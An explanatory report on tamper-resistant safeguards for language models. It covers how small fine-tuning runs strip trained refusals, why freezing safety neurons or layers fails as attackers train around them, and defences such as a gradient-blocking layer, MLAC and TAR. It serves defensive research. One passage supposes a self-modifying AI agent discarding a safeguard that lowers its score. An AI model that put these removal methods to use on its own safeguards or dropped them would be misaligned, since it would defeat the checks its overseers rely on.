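# Keeping parts of an AI model fixed against later training and self-modification

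## What it means for part of a model to stay fixed

A large language model's behaviour comes almost entirely from a long list of numbers called its weights, or parameters. A training process sets these numbers, and further training can change them after the developer has finished. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add further safeguards, such as a filter that checks each answer. Anyone who continues the training can weaken these safeguards, on purpose or without noticing. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build a model, or the larger system around it, so that some part of it stays fixed through later changes.

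### How training changes a model

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the result to the next. The model's final output is a probability for every possible next word. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this research, has about eight billion weights in 32 layers.

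During training, the model predicts the next word in text where the developers already know the right word. A formula called the loss turns each prediction into a penalty, which is high when the model gave the right word a low probability. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of text. If θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ).

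Fine-tuning is more of the same, applied to a model that has already been through training and usually with a much smaller dataset. Google Cloud describes it to customers as adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and a set of labelled answers. Suppose each example consists of standing instructions s, a user's message u and the answer a that the model ought to give. Fine-tuning then looks for the change in weights Δθ that makes this sum, taken over all the examples, as small as possible:

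Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

The sum covers only the examples in the dataset. If none of them shows the model refusing a dangerous request, no term gets worse when the model stops refusing such requests.

Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many people train an adapter instead. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves an original block of weights W unchanged and trains two thin blocks, B and A, whose product it adds to W. A square block with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, and a typical adapter for it trains around 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Google Cloud describes the result of a tuning job as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original. This new model may behave quite differently, even though every original weight is preserved.

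### Ten examples

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service without seeing its weights, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which anyone could download for free. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

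| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that stress obedience, with no overtly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

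(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions.)

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama it took five steps of gradient descent. Safety training, by comparison, uses thousands or millions of examples. The obedience examples passed every moderation tool the researchers tried. The last two rows involve only the kind of data a developer might use to make a model more helpful, not an attack.

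None of the test instructions appeared in the training examples, so the models had not simply memorised ten bad answers. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded in a policy brief on the same experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, that fine-tuning removes the guardrails and exposes behaviour the model already had. This seems right, since ten short examples can hardly teach a model to write malware. It also explains why removing the guardrails takes so much less training than creating them. Adding examples of proper refusals helped only in part. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, which was still more than ten times its rate before fine-tuning.

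Three years later, the finding still holds for newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, refused less than 30 percent of the time. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a hundred examples to reduce refusal from above 90 percent to 6 percent or lower in six models from four families. Fine-tuning can also still weaken refusal by accident. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treats it as established that a model often refuses far fewer harmful prompts after fine-tuning on data from a specialised field. Researchers have proposed more defences since 2023, and most of these are meant to keep something about the model fixed.

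### Three senses of "fixed"

In the narrowest sense, a component stays fixed if its parameters do not change, which anyone with both versions of the file can check by comparing them. In a second sense, it stays fixed if behaviour does not change, so the model still refuses a request that it refused last month. In a third sense, it stays fixed if it keeps its control over the whole system, meaning that what the system does still depends on it.

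Part of a model can stay fixed and still stop doing its job, as a locked thermostat can. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and locked inside a steel case so that nobody can touch the dial. If someone puts a lamp underneath it, the air around the thermostat stays warm while the house cools to 12 degrees, and the heating never comes on. If someone then removes the lamp and wires the boiler straight to the mains, the thermostat switches at the right temperature again, but the boiler runs all the time. In both cases, the thermostat itself is exactly as the installer left it.

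Language models can similarly change their behavior while part of them stays frozen. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and fine-tuned the rest on a hundred harmful examples. They chose that range because it covered the depth at which they could restore refusal in a compromised copy. The frozen layers were bit-for-bit identical afterwards, but the refusal rate fell from between 92 and 96 percent to 1 percent or less. The upper layers had learned to respond differently to the same outputs that the frozen layers still produced for a given prompt. Freezing did preserve refusal on this model when the attack used only five or ten harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed by twenty-five.

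An external filter can stay fixed and still stop catching harmful text. Developers commonly place filters before or after a model to catch harmful requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who run their own copy of the model can trivially switch these filters off. The filter's weights stay the same, and it would still flag every text it flagged before, but it no longer receives any text.

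A round of fine-tuning can shift every weight in a model slightly and leave nearly all its answers unchanged, so behaviour can stay fixed even when the weights do not. Comparing weights is therefore a poor test of whether a safeguard still works. It can flag a safeguard that still works, and it can miss one that has stopped working even though its own weights are the same.

### Who does the changing

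In this report, an optimizer is any person or process that changes a model in pursuit of some goal. A safeguard that works against one kind of optimizer may be useless against another. Four kinds matter here, and they differ mainly in what they can access.

The customer of a provider's fine-tuning service is in the weakest position. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines, where it keeps the weights. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the customer could set only the number of passes through the data. The provider can screen the examples, mix in safety data, freeze any part of the model and test the result before giving the customer access. OpenAI's screening missed the 2023 attacks, and Henderson and colleagues argued a few months later that fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones. That argument will soon matter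 less for OpenAI, which is ending its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to the service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and even active customers can create no new jobs from 6 January 2027. The notice gives no safety reason, but ending the service blocks this way of changing the model more completely than any defence in the weights could.

A well-meaning developer can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes a chat model to tutor high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never finds out that the fine-tuning weakened it. Because this developer wants the model to keep its refusals, the safeguard does not have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it. A safer training method, or a repair applied afterwards, may be enough. *Restoring General and Improving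 Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes one such repair, which copies a pattern associated with refusal from the original model's weights into those of the fine-tuned model.

An attacker who holds the weights is in a far stronger position. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines an open-weight model as a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. The attacker can choose the data and training method, unfreeze frozen layers, delete filters, and try again as often as money and patience allow. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. In their view, a defence can only make this harder, so it should be judged by how much training an attack needs, measured in steps, in tokens (the word fragments a model reads)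 or as a share of the compute used to train the original model.

The last optimizer is the AI system itself, when it is an agent that can edit its own code, retrain its own weights or build its successor. A safeguard can then be lost even if no outsider wants it gone, because a component that blocks certain actions lowers the score on any goal those actions would serve. A search for better-scoring versions will tend to drop the component unless the goal penalises its loss. The fine-tuning formula has the same gap, because it doesn't penalise the loss of refusals. But an AI agent modifying itself may also understand what the component is for, and may have access to everything around it.

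### When tampering counts as a success

Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the signals that pass between its layers, so that a safeguard weakens. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing models' resistance to tampering, counts tampering as successful if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general capability. In the main tests, this means its score on a standard exam falls by no more than 10 percent of the original score.

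The second condition is there because training can badly damage a model's abilities. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B look as harmful as possible. When they put no limit on the damage, the model's exam score fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state may agree to any request, but it is unlikely to be of much practical help to someone planning harm. Without the condition, a test would still count this as a success for the attacker. The condition also allows a defence to succeed by making the model lose its abilities when someone tampers with it. Hossain and colleagues use the limit to guard against attacks that merely exploit the harmfulness score, and do not claim that every real attacker needs a broadly capable model.

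That score is StrongREJECT. An automated grader reads each harmful request and the model's answer, then scores the answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Counting refusals would be cruder. Lee and colleagues compared a count of explicit refusals with a safety classifier's labels on 91,090 answers, and the two disagreed on about one in ten. In most of those cases, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but the classifier labelled it safe. StrongREJECT is also imperfect. Across tampered models, its increases correlate only moderately with increases on three other safety benchmarks (between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

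The capability test is MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. Most questions have ten possible answers, so blind guessing earns a little over 10 percent. The test serves as a proxy for other abilities. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, Hossain and colleagues found that scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least a tenth in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

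Neither measure suits a safeguard that consists of missing knowledge, because a model that never learned a dangerous subject might comply with a request and get everything wrong. Researchers who study this kind of safeguard in biology mostly use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has more than a thousand questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The benchmark is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, rather than the dangerous material itself, which would be unsafe to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model has related knowledge, but multiple-choice questions cannot establish whether it could guide someone through the practical work.

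## Freezing a safety component inside the model

Freezing is the most literal way to keep part of a model fixed. The developer marks certain weights, and the training program skips them at every update. A mask M holds 1 for each protected weight and 0 for every other. Each step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η(1 − M) ⊙ ∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate, L is the loss, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The update to a protected weight is therefore zero, and the weight stays the same.

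If refusal depends on a small, identifiable set of neurons or layers, then freezing them during later training should preserve refusal while the rest of the model learns. The idea looks promising because, since 2024, several research groups have found parts of language models whose removal destroys refusal and little else.

### Finding the part to freeze

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored individual weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance to refusal. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the slope of the loss on a set of refusals, |W × ∂L/∂W|, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the same score on ordinary instructions and selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than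 3 percent of the model's weights, chosen this way, made it comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. When they removed the top-scoring weights for refusal without excluding those that also ranked high for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, used a different test. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, switched it off, and measured how much the layer's output changed. A neuron counted as a safety neuron if the change exceeded a threshold for every harmful query in a test collection. Switching off safety neurons, about 0.5 percent of all neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 4.2 to 87.2 percent,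 while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0 percent.

Other researchers freeze whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a group of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model that are crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these are layers 6 to 14 of 32. The paper's training method, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), freezes these layers and trains the rest of the model.

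These maps agree poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that the first several layers handle safety together, and that 77 percent of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat are in the attention parts of the layers, which combine information from different words. *NeuronTune* (2025) reports safety neurons in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a peak in the middle. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) puts the share of safety neurons at about 5 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight. The argument for freezing also has a gap, because breaking refusal by removing a part shows that the original model needs that part, but not that refusal depends on nothing else or that the rest of the model could not learn to override it.

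*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found that safety neurons overlap heavily with the neurons that make a model helpful. *NeuronTune* found 64 to 104 neurons, depending on the threshold, that belonged to both its safety set and its utility set. Freezing shared neurons may make the model harder to adapt, but if they stay trainable, later training may remove the model's refusals.

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap in advance. Their method, RSN-Tune (robust safety neuron tuning), strengthens refusal by training only those safety neurons that ordinary text does not rely on. It freezes nothing during later fine-tuning. The hope is that later training will mostly change other neurons. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

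| Preparation before the mathematics training | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful score | Mistral-7B-Instruct, harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 79 |
| Training all safety neurons | 38 | 72 |
| RSN-Tune | 26 | 41 |

Before the mathematics training, the scores without preparation were 0 for Llama and 36 for Mistral. RSN-Tune barely reduced mathematics accuracy (26.2 percent on Llama, compared with 26.5 without it), but Llama still answered about a quarter of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models having too few safety neurons that do not overlap with the others.

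### Training around the frozen part

Wei and colleagues also tested freezing directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, the ordinary instruction dataset, while freezing the weights most important to refusal. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model then answered without a recognisable refusal phrase. This is a looser measure of harm than the GPT-4 grades that Qi and colleagues used.

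| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the damage by more than half after fine-tuning on ten examples, but made little difference after a hundred. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the original safety mechanism.

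A toy example shows how training an earlier layer can disable a frozen safety component. A frozen unit receives one number, h, from the layer before it and outputs the probability that the model refuses, p = sigmoid(10(h − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On a harmful input, the earlier layer produces h = 1, so the probability of refusal is sigmoid(5), or about 0.99. An attacker trains only the earlier layer, using the loss −log(1 − p), which falls as refusal becomes less likely. The slope of this loss with respect to h is 10p, or about 9.9. If the earlier layer has a trainable number that it adds to h, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.08 lowers h from 1 to about 0.2. The probability of refusal then falls to about sigmoid(−3), or 0.05.

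The unit is unchanged and would still produce a refusal if it received an h of 1. Freezing kept its weights fixed, but the gradient still passed through it to the layer below, and the unit's steep response to h made the attack faster.

A developer could close this route by freezing every layer below the unit as well, but an attacker can then train the layers above. Lee and colleagues, whose partly frozen Llama-3.1-8B stopped refusing after training on a hundred harmful examples, tested which layers the attack had damaged. They ran the original and tampered models on the same text and copied the original's output at one layer into the tampered model. If refusal returns, the layers above that point can still refuse when they receive the original signals. After an unrestricted attack, refusal returned when they copied the output of layer 15, but after an attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, it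 returned only when they copied the output of layer 27 or 28. The second attack had damaged higher layers and made larger changes to each weight matrix it could still train.

Training a small part of a model may be enough to make it stop refusing most harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues tested six models, and in four of them, training only the last layer reduced refusal to 13 percent or less. The other two were OLMo-2 models, and the larger one still refused at least 90 percent of harmful prompts. Training only the bottom four layers instead reduced refusal to 32 percent or less in all six models.

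Lee and colleagues also froze the exact bands that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had published for four models. Training on a hundred harmful examples reduced refusal from above 92 percent to between 0 and 19 percent, and they could not distinguish the result from that of freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the original results, because the original paper tested SPPFT on ordinary instruction data and backdoor data (examples that plant a hidden trigger), while Lee and colleagues used openly harmful questions and answers. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also cites two earlier lines of work in which freezing the located weights failed to preserve safety. A cryptographic proof that the frozen weights were unchanged would have succeeded in all these experiments.

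Counting refusals somewhat exaggerates the failure. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of their six models, 30 percent of the answers after the attack contained no standard refusal but were still rated as safe by an automated classifier, compared with 7 percent after an unrestricted attack. Two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. One only repeated a request for data-stealing software and added that this was illegal and unethical. On the larger OLMo-2 model, freezing reduced the share of unsafe answers from around 90 percent to between 23 and 63 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 90 percent of answers were still unsafe.

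### What a mostly frozen network can compute

Mathematicians have studied the more general question of how much a network's behaviour can change when most of its weights are frozen. Normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the numbers that pass between other layers, are an extreme case because they hold only a small share of a network's weights. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that changing these layers alone can make a sufficiently large frozen network reproduce a smaller target network exactly. For a target of width d, the construction needs d² normalisation parameters per layer, so the frozen network has to be much wider than the target. The proof constructs the right values directly, and according to the paper, ordinary gradient-based training might not find them.

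Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove similar results for LoRA adapters. An adapter's rank is the width of its two thin blocks, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. For a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, adapters can produce any smaller target network under a mild assumption if

rank ≥ (width of the frozen network) × (depth of the target) / (depth of the frozen network).

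A frozen network that is 1,000 units wide and 20 layers deep could therefore reproduce any smaller two-layer network with adapters of rank 100. For Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, Zeng and Lee show that a rank of half the embedding size is enough to match any target model of the same size. The embedding size is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. It is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a rank of 2,048 would be enough. At that rank, the adapter for a square block 4,096 wide has about 16.8 million trainable numbers, as many as the block itself contains.

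So freezing the original weights does not rule out any behaviour if an attacker can add large enough adapters. These theorems show what is possible in principle, but don't give the number of examples or training steps an attacker would need. In practice, removing refusal takes a much smaller change. Lee and colleagues attacked four models with short training runs using adapters of rank 16, then restored most refusals by deleting only the two largest components of the change to each weight matrix.

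### Blocking the gradient

In the toy example, the attack worked because the gradient passed through the frozen unit. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a frozen component meant to stop the gradient of harmful examples while letting other training continue. The paper assumes a partially protected open-weight release, in which the provider publishes most of the weights for anyone to train but protects a small safety component, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations.

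The component sits after the last Transformer layer. Let h be the row of numbers that the model has computed for one token, and let W be a fixed square matrix. The new layer outputs

O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h.

The product (hW)hᵀ is a single number, which can be called s, so the layer just multiplies h by s. Its name, the cubic layer, reflects the fact that h appears three times. During training, a gradient G arrives from the layers above, and calculus gives the gradient that continues to the layers below:

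∂L/∂h = (Ghᵀ)(hWᵀ) + (hGᵀ)(hW) + ((hWᵀ)hᵀ)G.

Every term contains either hW or hWᵀ. If both are zero for a harmful example, the sum is zero for any G, so the layers below learn nothing from that example.

To find W, Huang and colleagues run harmful questions and answers through the model and collect the resulting values of h. They look for the null space, which is the set of directions p that satisfy hp = 0 for every collected h. If the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this space, then W = VVᵀ gives hW = 0 for every collected h. W is symmetric, so hWᵀ = 0 too.

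Suppose h has only two entries and all harmful examples lie along (1, 0). The null space is then the line along (0, 1), so W keeps the second entry of h and sets the first to zero. A harmless example at (0.6, 0.8) gives hW = (0, 0.8) and s = 0.64, so its gradient can pass. A harmful example at (1, 0) gives hW = (0, 0), which blocks the gradient.

The layer also distorts the model's normal output, turning (0.6, 0.8) into (0.384, 0.512). An inverse adapter placed directly after it undoes this. If y is the cubic layer's output, then yWyᵀ = s³, so the adapter recovers the original by computing h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3). In the example, it divides by 0.64 and gets (0.6, 0.8) back. With the adapter, the two test models predicted the same most likely next word as the originals on all 500 harmless test samples.

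However, an exact adapter also cancels the gradient blocking. The cubic layer and the adapter together return h unchanged, so they also pass the gradient on unchanged. The adapter's slope grows as fast as the cubic layer's slope shrinks. When hW is exactly zero, the cubic layer outputs zero, and no adapter can recover h from that.

The working version therefore uses an explicit gate. The gate computes the ratio ‖hW‖/‖h‖, which is 0 for the harmful example above and 0.8 for the harmless one. If the ratio is at or below a threshold, the gate sets the gradient to zero. Huang and colleagues give other reasons for the gate, arguing that exact null spaces run out as harmful examples accumulate and that rounding errors leave small gradients. The gate is a rule in the training program, and nothing in the weights forces an attacker's own program to follow it, so something else, such as secure hardware,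 has to enforce it.

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful questions. The attack fine-tuned the last five Transformer layers. In the table, the safe pass rate is the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate lets through.

| Model and harmful data | Attack success before fine-tuning | After, no defence | After, with the gate | Safe pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
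| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails-H | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama, BeaverTails-H | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

The gate held attack success at its starting level in all six settings, but the test made this almost inevitable. Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in the defender's collection, which covered the attacker's training data. On JailbreakBench and HarmfulBench, they used the same 100 examples to build W and to carry out the attack. All five trainable layers were below the gate, so they could learn nothing from the harmful examples. The results confirm that the gate works as intended, but they are weak evidence about how it would handle an attacker who uses different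 examples.

Covering more examples is difficult. The maximum number of harmful samples for which an exact null space existed ranged from 13 to 91, depending on the model and dataset. Huang and colleagues can cover more by using directions in which hW is small rather than zero, but this makes harmful and harmless examples harder to separate. In their one test of this, which used 500 harmful samples, the safe pass rate was just over 60 percent.

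Later training can also shift h. When Huang and colleagues continued training Qwen on data unlike the calibration set, a low learning rate changed little. At a moderate rate, the gate still blocked all harmful examples but let through only 59 percent of harmless ones. At a high rate, it blocked no harmful examples.

The threat model is also narrow, covering only an attacker with about 100 harmful examples and a single 80 GB graphics processor. It excludes anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the protected part. Huang and colleagues argue that such attacks require substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. For that to hold, the component would need strong protection, because the cubic layer and its adapter leave the output unchanged, so the model would work just as well without them. Merging the component with neighbouring computations might make it harder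 to remove, but Huang and colleagues have done only a preliminary feasibility check.

### When the provider runs the training

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can enforce a freeze, because the customer cannot unfreeze a layer or remove a gate. Freezing can then protect against small amounts of harmful data, including data that a customer uploads by accident.

Lee and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them harmless. When five were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusal of harmful prompts to 10 percent or less. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model still refused 74 to 92 percent. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model left refusal at only 2 to 6 percent, so the choice of layers mattered here. With fifteen harmful examples, however, refusal fell to 8 to 14 percent even with layers 0 to 17 frozen.

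It is unclear how this would carry over to larger datasets. The freeze also worked when the dataset consisted of only five harmful examples, so the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. If so, a customer with 10,000 examples could overwhelm the freeze with far less than 5 percent harmful data. The limit also varies by model. With 25 harmful examples and no harmless ones, a freeze kept the refusal rate at 95 to 98 percent in the smaller OLMo-2 model, but at only 33 to 60 percent in Qwen2.5-14B.

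Freezing can also reduce the damage when the customer's data contains nothing harmful. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task, then measured its harmfulness under four ways of prompting it for harmful answers. The average harmfulness score was 53.8 without freezing, 34.0 with 10 percent of the weights frozen and 18.4 with half frozen.

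They got a better result, 14.7, by freezing just 10 percent of the weights in a different coordinate system. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ does not protect the sum, because training can still change w₂. But a training program that uses the sum and difference as its coordinates can freeze the sum and leave the difference free. Kim and colleagues do something similar for whole weight matrices. They run refusal examples through the model, find the main directions in each layer's inputs, and rewrite the weights in terms of those directions. Then they freeze the rewritten weights that most affect the loss on refusals.

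These results are much more encouraging than those of Wei and colleagues, who saw no benefit from freezing 48 percent of the weights once they trained on 50 examples. The two studies used models with different safety training and measured harm differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. The training data may also matter, because Alpaca trains a model to follow all kinds of instructions, which could work against refusal more directly than training on a narrow task.

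*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) objects that freezing inherently limits how well a model can adapt. In the mixed-data test by Lee and colleagues, freezing reduced adaptation only slightly. The average loss on held-out examples of the customer's task fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the lower layers frozen, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 when every layer could change.

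## Training weights so that fine-tuning them fails

Anyone who downloads a model can unfreeze its weights. Some researchers therefore leave all the weights trainable and try to find starting values from which harmful training either makes little progress or ruins the model.

It may be possible to train weights that resist fine-tuning, because a model's weights determine both its current outputs and how it responds to further training. Two models can give the same answers and still have very different gradients. Meta-learning uses this to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks in a few steps. The same methods can search for weights from which a particular task is hard to learn. Before release, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the original weights to make the next simulated attack less effective. The aim is to make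 attacks take more effort, and few supporters expect the protection to last forever.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). Licences and access controls stop working once a model's weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama did, so they argued that the weights need a built-in defence as a last resort. Their goal, which they called task blocking, was to make a harmful task so hard to learn that an attacker might as well start with an untrained model.

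Let S(θ, n) be the best score an attacker can reach on the harmful task with n examples, starting from weights θ and trying many training settings. The attacker's advantage from using the released model is

S(θ, n) − S(θ_random, n),

where θ_random is an untrained model of the same design. Blocking succeeds if this is zero or less. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version for computing costs, but they tested only this one.

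Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps and records the harmful loss ℓ_k after each step. It then changes the original weights to reduce

ℓ_desired − (1/K) Σ ℓ_k,

where ℓ_desired is the loss on a task the model should still do well. The minus sign rewards weights from which the simulated attacker ends up with a high loss. On a task with two labels, the model could achieve this by learning to give the wrong label every time, which an attacker could simply reverse. MLAC guards against this by letting the simulated attacker recalibrate its answers.

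The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a set of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender from text in which the researchers had replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". The test attackers could try 50 combinations of training settings and train for up to 1,000 steps, but they did about as well with the blocked model as with an untrained one. Simulating 16 steps of training was enough to achieve this. An older method, which only removes gender information from the model's current signals without simulating any training, gave no protection.

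That comparison is good evidence for simulating the attack, but the task was much simpler than anything a chat model does. The developer also has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), can protect either refusals or the absence of hazardous knowledge. For hazardous knowledge, it works as follows:

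1. Install an ordinary safeguard. The developer trains the model so that its internal signals on hazardous text line up with random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token. This safeguard does not have to resist tampering yet.
2. Copy the weights θ and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop, and its result is attack(θ).
3. Measure a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on other hazardous text using the attacked copy. The loss is low if the attack has failed.
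4. Compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights, but use it to update the original weights.
5. In the same update, include the gradient of a second loss, L_retain, which preserves the original model's general capability. Discard the copy and return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 750 times. Together they look for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

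where E is the average over several kinds of simulated attack, and the two λs set how much each goal counts.

In step 4, TAR approximates the gradient by assuming that a change to the original weights θ shifts the attacked weights by the same amount. If an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.4, and L_TR would fall if the 1.4 were slightly higher, TAR raises the 2.0. An exact gradient would have to account for how a change in θ affects all 64 updates that follow.

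The capability loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖².

L_LM is the usual next-word loss on harmless text x. The other part penalises any difference between the model's activations on that text, h_θ(x), and its activations just after step 1, h_θ₀(x).

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. MLAC is designed to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell. They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words and is highest when every word is equally likely. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. In one test on hazardous biology text, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, which means the model typically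 gave the right next word a probability below 0.1 percent.

Tamirisa and colleagues count a safeguard as tamper-resistant if it withstands many strong attacks that stay within a reasonable budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They ran 26 different attacks on the biology safeguard and 24 on each of the others. The hazard scores below are accuracies on WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent. General accuracy is the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, excluding those related to the hazard. Among the four alternatives in the main comparison, LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, did best after the attacks.

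| Subject | Hazard score, no defence | LLMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General accuracy, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

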